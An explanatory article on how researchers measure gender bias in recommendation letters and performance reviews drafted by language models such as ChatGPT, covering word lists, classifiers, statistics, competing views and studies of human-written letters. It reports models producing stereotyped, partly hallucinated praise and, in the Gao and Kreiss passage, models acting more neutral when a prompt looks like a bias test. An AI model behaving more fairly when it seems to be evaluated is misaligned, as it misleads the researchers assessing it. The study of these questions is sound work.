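# Gender bias in recommendation letters and performance reviews written by language models

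## How gendered wording is defined and counted

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft recommendation letters and performance reviews. A draft shows gender bias if its wording changes with the gender of the person described while the other facts about the person stay the same. Most research on this bias takes its definitions, and often its word lists, from psychologists' work on letters written by people.

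In an early example from *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for one reference letter for Kelly and another for Joseph, a female and a male student at UCLA, both aged 22. ChatGPT described Kelly as "a pleasure to work with" and a "well-liked member" of the academic community, and Joseph as "a natural leader and role model for his peers". The prompts gave no record for either student, so Kelly's teamwork and Joseph's leadership are both hallucinated, meaning that the supplied facts do not support them. The researchers chose this one pair as an illustration, and it cannot establish a pattern. Doing that requires defining the two kinds of praise and counting them over many letters.

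### Agentic language, communal language and doubt-raisers

In 1966, the psychologist David Bakan distinguished "agency", a person's drive to assert, master and stand apart, from "communion", the drive to join and cooperate. Social role theory, which Alice Eagly and her co-authors developed, explains why people associate agency with men and communion with women. People more often see men in positions of authority and women in caring work, and they infer that men are assertive by nature and women warm. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) based their study of academic letters, *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, on this theory, and later work on language models largely follows their definitions.

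Agentic language presents a person as acting, leading, achieving or deciding, with words such as "leader" or "confident". Communal language presents a person as caring, helpful or cooperative, with words such as "compassionate" or "well-liked". Both are praise, but communal praise may count for less in hiring, as Madera and colleagues found for academic posts.

A doubt-raiser is a phrase that weakens an endorsement through hedging, faint praise or an irrelevant remark. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan et al., 2024) contrasts "She can do the job" with "She is the best for the job". A phrase can raise doubt whether or not it contains agentic words. "He might one day make a confident leader" contains two agentic words but is still a lukewarm endorsement.

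These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest, and terms with nearly the same meaning can fall into different ones. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) applied dictionaries to ChatGPT's letters in which "diligent" is an achievement word, but "hard worker" is on a list of terms that letter writers should avoid.

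### How a name can change the wording

A user can get a first draft by entering just a name, age, gender and current position, as in an example from AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024). The model then writes the letter one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, based on the prompt and everything written so far, and draws one. The name and pronouns therefore affect every draw. If "warm" follows "She is a" slightly more often than it follows "He is a" in the training text, the model will tend to pick it slightly more often for women, and once "warm" is in the letter, "supportive" becomes more likely later on.

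Language models do associate occupations with gender. Kaplan and colleagues describe a test in which the developers of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, gave it openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of a male and a female continuation. The male continuation was more likely for most occupations, but the female one was more likely for "nurse" and "receptionist". Mao and colleagues suggest that the further training and filtering developers apply after the initial training could have weakened what the models learned from biased text. How much of this bias appears in a finished letter therefore has to be measured for each model.

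### Counting words

Suppose a model drafts one letter for Mark and another for Anna, using prompts that differ only in the name and pronouns.

| | Mark's letter | Anna's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 300 | 300 |
| Words on the agentic list | 7 | 6 |
| Words on the communal list | 2 | 3 |
| Adjectives | 24 | 24 |
| Uses of "confident" among them | 2 | 1 |
| Sentences | 15 | 15 |
| Sentences classed as agentic | 10 | 9 |

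The letters here are invented, but their word proportions are realistic. The letters that Mao and colleagues collected from ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025 were about 300 words long, and roughly 8% of the words were adjectives, 2.1% were agentic and 0.9% were communal.

The oldest and still the commonest measure is the word-list count:

share = words on the list ÷ all words in the letter

Agentic words make up 2.33% of Mark's letter (7 ÷ 300) and 2.00% of Anna's (6 ÷ 300). Communal words make up 0.67% and 1.00%. Most studies of letters calculate these shares with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program with more than 100 built-in dictionaries, to which researchers can add their own. Kaplan and colleagues built an agentic and a communal dictionary from a systematic review of medical residency letters, and Mao and colleagues reused both. Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic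 Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, wrote a dictionary for doubt-raising language. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also uses this method, applying German agentic and communal word lists to résumés written by language models.

A count of this kind is transparent and anyone can repeat it, but it ignores context. "She worked under a confident leader" adds two agentic words to Anna's total, though neither describes her. The lists also have gaps, as the Kelly and Joseph paragraphs show. The agentic list in the appendix of Wan and colleagues has ten entries, including "assert", "ambitio\*" and "independen\*" (the asterisk stands for any ending). None of them matches any word in the Joseph paragraph, not even in "natural leader". Their communal list matches "interpersonal" twice in the Kelly paragraph. Their list of standout words, such as "exceptional" and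 "excellent", has three matches for Kelly and none for Joseph, so a reader who counted only standout words would conclude that ChatGPT had favoured Kelly.

The choice of measure matters just as much for human writing. In *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations*, Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2021) found no bias against women in 2,206 letters when they used the standard lists, and then used their own measures.

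LIWC's summary scores need separate care because they measure less than their names suggest. "Clout" is meant to capture status and confidence, but the program computes it by adding up words such as "we", "you" and social terms and subtracting words such as "I" and negations. A letter that often mentions friends and family can therefore score high on clout even if it never mentions the candidate's authority.

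Word lists need someone to decide in advance which words matter. The odds ratio needs no such decision, because it ranks whatever words occur. For an adjective, Wan and colleagues compute:

odds ratio = (uses of the word in men's letters ÷ uses of all other adjectives there) ÷ (the same fraction for women's letters)

"Confident" is 2 of Mark's 24 adjectives and 1 of Anna's 24, so the ratio is (2 ÷ 22) ÷ (1 ÷ 23), or 2.09. A ratio above 1 means the word is used relatively more often for men, and below 1, for women.

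That 2.09 means little, because a single word can change it so much. If one of Anna's other adjectives had been a second "confident", the ratio would be exactly 1, and if she had received no "confident" at all, the formula would divide by zero. Ratios for rare words vary widely in small samples, which is why Wan and colleagues pooled words into nine categories for a first batch of 120 letters and used single-word ratios only for a batch of several thousand. Even in the larger batch, "actress" and "mother" were among the nouns most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women. They rank high because English has separate words for the two sexes, so they aren't evidence of whom the model describes as a leader.

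### Classifying sentences

An agency classifier is a model trained to label each sentence as agentic or communal. It can pick up "unafraid to challenge the status quo" as agentic although no single word there would appear on a typical list. The score for a letter is:

agency score = agentic sentences ÷ all sentences

In Mark's letter, 10 of the 15 sentences are agentic, a share of 0.667. In Anna's, 9 of 15 are, a share of 0.600, so the gap is 0.067. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) report this quantity in *Contaminated Collaboration*. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) instead subtract the communal percentage from the agentic one, which gives 33.3 for Mark and 20.0 for Anna. This doubles the gap from 6.7 points to 13.3, because each additional agentic sentence also means one fewer communal sentence. Anyone comparing the two papers therefore has to halve Wan and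 Chang's gap.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the method. Wan and Chang tested several methods on 373 sentences and report an accuracy of 46.65% for word matching, 66.49% for the classifier that Wan and colleagues used in 2023, and 91.69% for their own.

The first of those numbers is worse than chance and exactly matches the score of a rule that calls every sentence communal. The test set held 199 agentic and 174 communal sentences, so that rule would be right 46.65% of the time (174 ÷ 373). The other accuracy statistics in the same table also fit the rule to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that word matching found almost nothing in these sentences and defaulted to one answer. This is good evidence that word lists cannot label single sentences, but weaker evidence against counting words over a whole letter or hundreds of letters, where a list can miss most agentic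 phrases and still detect a difference in the few it catches.

The 91.69% figure also calls for some caution. Wan and Chang built their data by having ChatGPT rewrite each of a set of sentences from Wikipedia biographies twice, once to sound agentic and once to sound communal. Two annotators checked the labels and agreed closely with the intended ones, but the test sentences were still written by a model to be clearly agentic or communal. Real letters contain plenty of sentences that are neither, such as "I have known her for two years". The annotators could mark a sentence as neutral, but the finished classifier must label every sentence agentic or communal. The 2023 classifier by Wan and colleagues had an accuracy of around 90% on their own synthetic test set, which dropped to 66.49% on the next team's sentences. There is no strong reason to assume that the newer classifier would avoid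 a similar drop.

Errors that fall equally on both labels and both genders make a real gap look smaller. If a classifier is right with probability *a* on every sentence, the gap it finds is on average the true gap multiplied by 2*a* − 1. A true gap of 0.067 between letters like Mark's and letters like Anna's would appear as about 0.056 at 91.69% accuracy and about 0.022 at 66.49%. Errors that depend on gender are worse because they can create a gap where none exists, as would happen if a classifier treated the word "she" as a communal cue. Wan and Chang guard against this by including an agentic and a communal version of every source sentence, so women should appear equally often under both labels.

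### From two letters to many

Because the model draws its words at random from the likely ones, the same prompt gives a different letter each time. One extra "confident" for Mark may be luck. Researchers therefore generate many letters for each gender and ask whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce. The usual tool is the t-test:

t = (men's average − women's average) ÷ √(*s*₁² ÷ *n*₁ + *s*₂² ÷ *n*₂)

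Here *s* is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group, and *n* is the number of letters in the group. If letters for men average 2.33% agentic words and letters for women 2.00%, as with Mark and Anna, and *s* is 0.67 points in both groups, then 30 letters per gender give a t of 0.33 ÷ 0.173 = 1.93. This is just below the value of about 2.00 needed for a p-value under 0.05, the conventional threshold. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no influence. With 100 letters per gender, the same averages and spread give a t of 3.52 and a p-value of about 0.0005.

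Nothing about the letters has changed between those two calculations, only their number. A t-value mixes the size of a difference with the size of the sample. Cohen's d, the effect size, removes the sample:

*d* = difference between the averages ÷ typical spread

For the invented letters, the effect size is 0.33 ÷ 0.67, or 0.50, and it would be the same for 30 letters or 3,000. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but Kaplan and colleagues use 0.3 and 0.6. In a 300-word letter, the effect here amounts to a difference of one agentic word.

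A large t can accompany a small *d*. Wan and colleagues report a t of 10.47 for agency in ChatGPT's letters, but with some 3,000 letters per gender, that implies a *d* of only about 0.27. Hossain and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write 400 career plans for men and 400 for women, under an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The agency scores were 0.610 and 0.591, with a spread of about 0.16 in each group. This gives a *d* of 0.115 and a t of 1.62, so the difference could be due to chance.

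Small studies can overlook a real difference. With 100 names per gender, Kaplan and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.4. Mao and colleagues, with 30 pairs of letters, had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.53. A finding of "no significant difference" in either study therefore doesn't rule out smaller effects. *d* also doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the gendered wording.

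There is one more trap. LIWC makes it easy to test dozens of categories at once, and at a threshold of 0.05 about one test in twenty comes out significant by luck alone. Mao and colleagues compared 30 categories and summary scores, leaving aside two that served as controls, so one or two chance findings would be unsurprising, and they mention no correction for this. Kaplan and colleagues applied a false-discovery correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold:

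threshold for the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values = (*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.05

The largest p-value that stays within its threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one. Suppose that comparing 100 letters like Mark's with 100 like Anna's on five word lists gives p-values of 0.0005, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30, with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results count as significant, but the fourth does not, although it would if it were the only test. The older Bonferroni correction would hold all five to 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 and keep only the first. Kaplan and colleagues preferred the milder procedure because it discards fewer real differences, though on average up to about one in twenty of the results it keeps may be false.

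### Why the prompts come in pairs

These calculations can show that two sets of letters differ, but not why. If a hospital found more agentic words in its letters about male applicants than in those about female applicants, the gap might come from gender. It might also come from differences in specialty, research record, who wrote the letters, or how well the writers knew the applicants. Researchers can adjust statistically for the factors they have recorded, but unrecorded factors can still affect the result.

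A paired prompt avoids most of this by using two requests that are identical except for the name, pronouns or stated gender of the person described. For example, Mark and Anna have the same degree, supervisor and two years in the laboratory. Any systematic difference across many letters must then come from the words that changed. No one can run this experiment on real candidates, because no two are identical in everything but gender. Wan and colleagues got close by taking Wikipedia biographies and producing a male and a female version of each.

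Pairing also sharpens the statistics. Letters from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and a paired t-test uses this by looking only at the difference inside each pair:

t = average difference within pairs ÷ (*s* of those differences ÷ √*n*)

If the 30 differences between paired letters like Mark's and Anna's have a mean of 0.33 points and a standard deviation of 0.67, the paired test gives a t of 2.7, compared with 1.93 for the unpaired test on 30 letters per gender. The increase depends on how similar the paired letters are, and it disappears if they are no more alike than any two letters.

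The weak point of the design is that names like "Kelly" and "Joseph" differ in more than gender. A first name can also suggest a generation, an ethnic background and a social class, and a model can respond to any of them. Kaplan and colleagues used 100 historically male and 100 historically female American names, which should average out the quirks of any single name. Mao and colleagues used only two names, Hannah and Eric, but repeated all 30 pairs with an applicant called Alex and changed only the pronouns. The word categories that differed between men and women were not the same in the two rounds. Either the names affected the letters in ways the pronouns did not, or some of the differences were due to chance. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only one letter per prompt.

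## Three views of AI-drafted evaluations

Researchers who count gendered words in the same way can still disagree about what a supervisor writing a letter should do. Critics of AI drafting argue that language models reproduce a stereotype that keeps women out of jobs, so nobody should send a draft without checking it. Sceptics answer that it is too early to make a general claim of bias, because the measured differences depend heavily on the prompt and the measure. Reformers argue that the evaluations people write without help are already biased, and that a well-designed drafting tool could improve on them. Few researchers fit only one of these descriptions, and some papers contain results that support a different view from the one they defend.

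### Critics: drafts carry a stereotype that costs women jobs

Wan and colleagues set out the critics' reasoning in 2023. Biases a model learns from internet text reappear in its letters, which praise men for agentic traits (such as confidence and ambition) and women for communal ones (such as warmth and helpfulness). Readers tend to find agentic candidates more hirable. A supervisor who thinks equally well of a male and a female student, and sends both drafts unread, may therefore unintentionally give the man the stronger letter. The researchers warn that this could end up "sabotaging application success rates for female applicants".

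They also argue that models amplify the stereotype when they invent things. In ChatGPT's letters for women, the sentences that the supplied biography did not support were less agentic than the letters as a whole. But the same seems to be true of the letters for men. The test for men was only whether their unsupported sentences were more agentic than the full letters, and its p-value of 1.00 implies that they were less so. Unsupported sentences often contain general praise, such as "a joy to work with", which may be less agentic whoever it describes. The claim that models reproduce the stereotype therefore has better support than the claim that invention makes it worse.

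Critics don't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, doubts that developers can remove the bias from their training data and predicts "perennial problems". Some recent evidence supports her prediction. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports more communal wording in responses to the female version of its prompts across models, and a larger gender gap for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1 in one of its two sets of texts. Those texts were persuasive messages, though, not recommendation letters.

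The critics' practical advice is milder than their warnings. Wan and colleagues still call the models "great writing assistants or first drafts" and ask users to be careful. The weakest part of their argument is the claim that gendered wording affects who gets hired. They measured only the wording and took its effect on hiring from earlier research on letters written by people. They don't always report that research accurately. For example, they say Madera and colleagues' 2009 study found that gendered letters helped men win medical residencies, but that study was about academic posts.

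### Sceptics: the result depends on the test

A claim that ChatGPT favours men in letters covers the many different requests that supervisors type, but a study tests only a few of them. The sceptic argues that if the result changes from one request to the next, we can't infer much about the other requests from any single result.

Results of this kind can change with the wording of the prompt. In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan and colleagues found that letters for women's names contained fewer agentic words than letters for men's names when the prompt asked for a letter for an early career award, but more when a longer prompt named a more elaborate award. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that wording also mattered in tasks other than letter writing. They tested which pronoun six models would use for a person with, for example, long hair or a moustache, and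 the answers shifted when the prompt mentioned gender or contained an explicit instruction. The size of the shift depended on the metric. When they reworded the prompts of two published bias tests, the bias scores changed and in some cases reversed.

Gao and Kreiss call such measurements brittle, but they do not say that claims of bias are premature, and some of their evidence supports the critics. When a prompt looked like a test of gender bias, the models consistently used "he" less and "they" more, so they may look more neutral in a study than they are in ordinary use. It is uncertain how far this applies to letters, and it probably varies between studies. A prompt that describes Kelly as a "female student", as one of Wan and colleagues' does, draws more attention to gender than one that simply refers to Hannah as "she".

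Mao and colleagues side with the critics, but their study provides the sceptics' best evidence from letters by a recent model. They collected two rounds of letters from ChatGPT-5.0, and only four of 60 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about three. Agentic, communal and achievement words did not differ significantly in either round. The researchers still conclude that the drafts contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences, and they recommend structured review, training and standard templates.

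They argue that ChatGPT described women in more interpersonal terms in both rounds, with more communication words, such as "persuasive", in the first and more prosocial words, such as "loyal", in the second. But a systematic difference should appear in both rounds, and neither of these did. The data better support the narrower conclusion that any difference under these prompts was probably not large.

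### Reformers: a tool could correct what people write

Kaplan and colleagues describe biased human letters as an "intriguing opportunity" for chatbots. If a tool could avoid the biases that letter writers don't notice in themselves, they suggest, it might lower a barrier to careers in medicine. As a related use of AI, they cite Textio, a company that sells software that suggests changes to job advertisements. But after seeing ChatGPT's letters, they recommend caution and advise writers to keep using the published checklists for avoiding gendered language.

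In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) of the University of Chicago argue outright for using AI writing assistants. They say other remedies have a mixed record. Bias training asks people to notice and suppress their own stereotypes, which takes effort and often changes little, while role models work only if people draw the right lesson from them. An autocomplete tool can act earlier, while someone is choosing a word, and make "analytical" as easy to write about a woman as "supportive". This may also change the writer's opinion, because people's attitudes tend to move towards what they have said, an effect psychologists call "saying is believing". Liu and colleagues describe writing assistants as "low-cost, scalable stereotype interventions".

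In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, an assistant suggested competence words for a female candidate and neutral ones for an equally qualified man. Participants then described her as more competent, and the salaries they offered the two no longer differed significantly. Their hiring choices did not change significantly. They were also less likely to pick the woman as the colleague they would enjoy working with, which Liu and colleagues read as a possible backlash against women who seem less warm than people expect.

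This argument supports a tool designed to counter stereotypes, not whatever ChatGPT writes by default. Liu and colleagues don't claim that AI is less biased than people, and they mention recent work suggesting that it is at least as biased. They also want users to know what the tool is doing, whether they use it in a training programme, through an employer that has opted in, or on their own. Most participants in the experiment did not realise that the suggestions were steering them. An important open question for the reformers is whether the tool would work as well on people who had been told.

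A less ambitious approach is to ask the assistant only to be neutral. Hossain and colleagues had students write career plans for men and women with matching biographies. Students without AI already described the men as more agentic, and those with a neutrally instructed assistant suggested the fewest gender-stereotyped jobs. But a deliberately biased assistant widened the gap in agency, a result critics can cite. Hossain and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Baumler and Daumé, in which stereotypes persisted in stories people wrote with AI even when the model suggested words that contradicted them.

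Companies that sell hiring software make similar claims and have a commercial interest in doing so. Sapia, which sells AI-scored assessments, claims in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces* that showing evaluators an AI score removed gender bias from their decisions. Even if that is true, a finding about scores tells us little about AI-drafted letters or reviews.

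### What would change their minds

The three views depend to different degrees on whether a gender difference exists in the drafts. Critics would lose the basis of their argument if large paired tests of current models, with a full record in each prompt, found gaps close to zero. Sceptics should accept that a difference exists, at least for a given prompt, once an independent team has repeated the result with a correction for multiple comparisons. Reformers can accept either answer because they plan to redesign the tool anyway, but a gap that survived every redesign would be a problem for their view.

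Sceptics care more about whether the difference is stable. They would have to accept a general claim of bias if word lists and classifiers showed a gap in the same direction across real requests from supervisors, and again in later models. If the direction kept reversing, critics could still tell people to check their drafts, but they could no longer say that women fare worse on average. Reversals would also be a problem for reformers, because an employer can't rely on a tool that treats men and women alike under one prompt and favours men under another.

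The studies of ChatGPT's letters don't compare them directly with human writing, so it is harder to say whether drafts are worse. Mao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may be more neutral than human writers, but they did not test this. A good test would have the same supervisors write about the same candidates with and without an AI draft. If the unaided letters had the wider gender gap, critics would have to accept that discouraging AI drafts could hurt women. If they had almost no gap, reformers would have little to correct. Sceptics would want the ranking of the two kinds of letter to hold on several measures before believing it.

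The reformers' premise that human writing is gender-biased is disputed. *Evaluation of Gender Bias in Psychiatry Residency Letters of Recommendation* (2026) found no meaningful evidence of bias in letters to one American programme, and a systematic review cited by Mao and colleagues found no significant bias against women in letters for orthopaedic residencies.

Critics and reformers both rely on the idea that wording affects readers' decisions. If selection committees chose the same candidates whichever version of a letter they read, critics would have to drop the claim about lost jobs, though they could still object to the stereotype itself. Reformers would lose much of the benefit they hope for. The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't show whether wording has this effect, because the people who judged the candidates had also written the evaluations. Sceptics would be most persuaded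 by a measure of wording that reliably predicted decisions, because they would then have a reason to trust it over other measures.

Models may also read the letters. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favoured female candidates when screening equally qualified résumés. If they treated letters the same way, critics would have to limit their claim about lost jobs to letters read by humans.

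Critics worry that the bias will accumulate over time. Gem Dale, a lecturer in human resources, told Scientific American that people who use these systems carelessly are "just sending the issue back out into the world". This assumes that supervisors don't edit out the gendered wording, which could be checked by comparing drafts with final letters. Sceptics would need to see the gender gap in submitted letters grow over several years after drafting tools came into use, measured the same way throughout. Reformers need to know whether a benefit can accumulate too. Liu and colleagues claim only to have changed impressions "at least temporarily", and if writers returned to their old habits without the tool, employers would have to keep using it.

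The three views also differ on what should replace an unchecked draft. Critics favour human review. They would need a stricter rule if trials showed that reviewers miss gendered wording, and could relax it if an automatic correction caught such wording reliably. Reformers have to choose between neutral suggestions and ones that counter the stereotype, and repeated evidence of backlash would favour neutral ones. Sceptics would want any correction to work on prompts that its designers had not tried, since Gao and Kreiss warn against mistaking "prompt compliance for true debiasing". Experiments alone can't settle this dispute, because people can agree on what a correction does and still disagree about whether fairness means using the same words for everyone.

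## What letters and reviews written by people show

Critics and reformers both assume that people describe women and men differently in letters and reviews. Researchers have tested this mostly on archives of real letters. The older studies found differences, but several newer ones found very little. Researchers can rarely tell from an archive whether a difference comes from the writer or from the person described.

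### The studies behind the stereotype

Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, read 312 recommendation letters for faculty hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Of the letters, 89 were for women, 222 for men and one for a couple. Men wrote 85% of all the letters. The letters for women and men differed more in content than in length, which averaged 227 words for women and 253 for men.

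| Share of letters with: | For women | For men |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doubt-raiser | 24% | 12% |
| A basic element missing | 15% | 6% |
| "Grindstone" words for effort, such as "hardworking" | 34% | 23% |
| "Compassionate", or "relates well to patients and staff" | 16% | 4% |
| "Accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
| "Standout" words, such as "superb" | 63% | 58% |
| Any mention of research | 48% | 50% |

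The basic elements of a recommendation letter are the writer's relationship to the applicant, some detail of the applicant's record, and some evaluation of that record. In one incomplete letter, the writer explained how he knew the applicant and called her "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with", but gave no detail of her work and did not evaluate her achievements.

The last two rows of the table show almost no disadvantage for women. Trix and Psenka had the impression that the men's letters contained stronger praise, so they also counted repetitions. Among letters with at least one standout word, those for men had an average of 2.0 and those for women 1.5. Among letters that mentioned research, 62% of the men's did so more than once, compared with 35% of the women's. These differences may be real, but the researchers chose this measure after the first count had failed to match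 their impression, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The doubt-raiser result depends on judgement. Trix and Psenka counted "she requires only a minimum amount of supervision" as potentially negative, though many supervisors would mean it as praise. The letters also said "he" or "she", so whoever coded them could tell the applicant's gender. The reported p-value of 0.01 is about what a simple test gives when it treats every letter as independent. But each applicant had about three letters, so the 89 letters for women describe only around 30 women. If letters about the same person resemble each other, the p-value overstates the evidence.

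*A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) used word lists instead of human readers to analyse 886 letters. The letters were for 235 men and 42 women who had applied for a chemistry or biochemistry post at a large American research university. The men and women had similar qualifications, and their letters were mostly alike. Letters for women were just as positive, emphasised ability and research as much, and did not contain significantly more tentative language. However, letters for men contained significantly more standout words.

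That exception is hard to interpret because the standout list is so broad. It includes "most" and any word ending in "-est", which covers "brightest" and "finest" but, taken literally, also includes "honest", "interest" and "request". The grindstone list is similarly broad, since it includes every word that begins with "work".

Madera and colleagues' 2009 study, *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, covers 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior posts in a psychology department between 1998 and 2006. The analysis accounted for multiple letters about the same applicant and adjusted for seven features of the application, including publications, honours, courses taught and years of postdoctoral work.

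After these adjustments, letters for women contained more communal adjectives (β = −0.16, with women coded 1 and men 2) and more words about other people (β = −0.12). Letters for men contained more agentic adjectives (β = 0.16). The fourth measure, a broader index of words about thinking, acting and achieving, did not differ by gender (β = 0.04).

Here β is the change in the wording, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the coded gender. Gender in this sample has a standard deviation of 0.50, so the gap between men and women is about twice β:

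*d* ≈ 0.16 ÷ 0.50 = 0.32

Letters for men used more agentic adjectives than letters for women, by 0.32 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. These adjectives made up 0.81% of the words, with a standard deviation of 0.29 percentage points between applicants. The gap is therefore about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra agentic adjective for men in every 1,000 words. Madera and colleagues acknowledge that one or two words can make a difference, and argue that small disadvantages can add up over a career.

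It is also uncertain how well these counts capture the impression a letter makes. Three coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how agentic and how communal the applicants seemed, and their ratings correlated with the four word counts at only 0.12 to 0.19. The correlations are statistically significant, but each count accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings.

*Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2019), by Madera and a partly different team, found more doubt-raisers, such as "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid", in letters for women. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of colour, notes that this held after controls for productivity and postdoctoral experience. The result supports Trix and Psenka on doubt-raisers, while Schmader and colleagues' result did not. However, like the 2009 study,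 it comes from 624 letters for eight assistant professor posts, so the two studies almost certainly use the same archive and are not independent.

Dutt and colleagues (2016) judged the overall strength of 1,224 recommendation letters for geoscientists instead of counting words. They found that women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one, as *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (2023) reports. This difference is much larger than the differences in word counts, and a letter's strength matters more to an applicant than its number of communal adjectives. However, a less enthusiastic letter may reflect a weaker record.

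### Small, absent and reversed differences

Most of the newer studies come from American medicine, where residency and fellowship programmes receive hundreds of letters a year. Their findings differ, even on the length of letters. According to Mao and colleagues, a 2021 systematic review by Khan and colleagues found that where studies reported a difference, letters for women were often shorter. Kobayashi and colleagues, however, found that letters for women in orthopaedics were marginally longer. The orthopaedic review by Burkhart and colleagues found no significant bias against women, although the individual studies had mixed results.

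*Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* (Lin, Oh and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,318 letters for 254 men and 186 women. The two groups had similar exam scores, grades and numbers of academic and service activities. The researchers compared the letters on nearly 90 measures from LIWC, a text-analysis program, and found significant differences on four. Men's letters scored higher on "authenticity" and had more leisure words, such as "movie", while women's had more words for feeling and for biological processes.

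With 90 tests at a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce four or five significant results. Lin and colleagues found four, with p-values from 0.023 to 0.047, and mention no correction for multiple tests. None would remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, where the most lenient threshold for these four would be about 0.0022. The effect sizes are tiny, at about 0.11 to 0.13. Lin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their results are consistent with earlier work, and suggest that the shortage of leisure words may reflect an emphasis on women's work ethic. The data fit the simpler reading that the letters hardly differed. But the study did not use dedicated agentic and communal word lists, so it is not a direct test of the stereotype.

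Feldman, Papageorge and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants*, counted agentic and communal terms in 1,707 letters for 553 applicants. Neither category differed significantly by the applicant's gender, whether the writer was a man or a woman. Contrary to the stereotype, letters for women used more leadership terms, including "leadership" and "mastery", and letters for men had more about humility and integrity. But "compassion" and "husband" were also more common in letters for women. The study compared 30 themes and many individual words, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

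Feldman and colleagues also report that letters for men were longer, averaging 518.2 words compared with 491.7 for women. These figures appear to be swapped, so the women's letters were probably longer. Three quarters of the letters were for men, so the averages as printed would give an overall mean of about 511.5 words, but the paper reports 498.4. Swapping the averages gives exactly 498.4, and the reported spreads also fit only with the swap.

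Studies of other specialties also produced null results. The main analysis in Rana and colleagues' 2026 study of neurology found no significant differences between 192 letters for men and 239 for women. An analysis by academic rank found that full professors used more gendered language for men (p = 0.002), but this was one of many subgroup comparisons. *Differences in international medical graduates' letters of recommendation by gender* reports the average number of communal words in fellowship letters for lung and intensive care medicine, for four combinations of letter writer and applicant background. In every combination, the averages for male and female applicants differed by no more than a quarter of a word, and a typical letter had about four such words.

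These results add to the null results already mentioned, from psychiatry letters and from Bernstein and colleagues' count with the standard lists. A small sample or an unsuitable list could easily explain a null result in one specialty, but it is harder to explain so many this way. This is particularly true of the cardiothoracic surgery study, which had more than twice as many letters as Madera and colleagues' study and counted the same two kinds of language.

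### Performance reviews

Managers have usually watched an employee for a year before writing a review, and they often have to comment on weaknesses, which recommenders can leave out. Gendered wording could therefore take a different form in reviews than in letters. The best-known commercial figures on reviews cover criticism and comments on personality more than warmth.

*Clichés, exaggerations, overstatements* (Snyder, 2024) describes Textio's yearly analyses of performance reviews. Textio sells software for improving such feedback, and Snyder used to run the company. The 2022 analysis covered more than 25,000 reviews from 253 organisations. Snyder reports that women get 22% more feedback about their personalities than everyone else, whatever their performance level, and that their feedback is less actionable and has fewer specific examples. The 2024 analysis covered reviews of more than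 23,000 people. On average, 27% of the sentences in high performers' reviews contained problematic feedback, such as a cliché, an exaggeration or a comment on a fixed trait. For high-performing women, the share was 38%.

The second comparison understates the gap between men and women because the 27% includes women. If half of the high performers were women, the figure for men would be 16%. The first comparison is harder to interpret without knowing how common personality feedback is. A 22% increase could be a rise from 50 comments per 1,000 sentences to 61, or from 5 to about 6.

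Snyder's article gives neither error margins nor the accuracy of the method that labels sentences as problematic, and Textio benefits commercially if employers believe their reviews are biased. The figures may still be right, and the sample, drawn from 253 organisations, is broader than any archive of letters from one department. But outsiders can't check the result, and Snyder doesn't say whether the women and men did the same kinds of work. If women more often worked with clients, for example, managers might have had more reason to comment on their manner.

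Evaluations of medical students resemble workplace reviews more closely than recommendation letters do. *Let's rethink letters of recommendation* (2023), an opinion post on KevinMD, mentions a 2019 analysis of third-year evaluations in which faculty commented more often on women's personal attributes, using words like "lovely". This agrees with Textio's finding about personality, though a brief mention in an opinion post is weak support.

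### Why a gap in real letters may not be bias

The comparisons in these archives are all between different people, so a difference in wording may reflect a difference in their records. Trix and Psenka raise this possibility themselves, asking whether the women were less prepared, or had kept a low profile during stressful training and so had fewer achievements to report.

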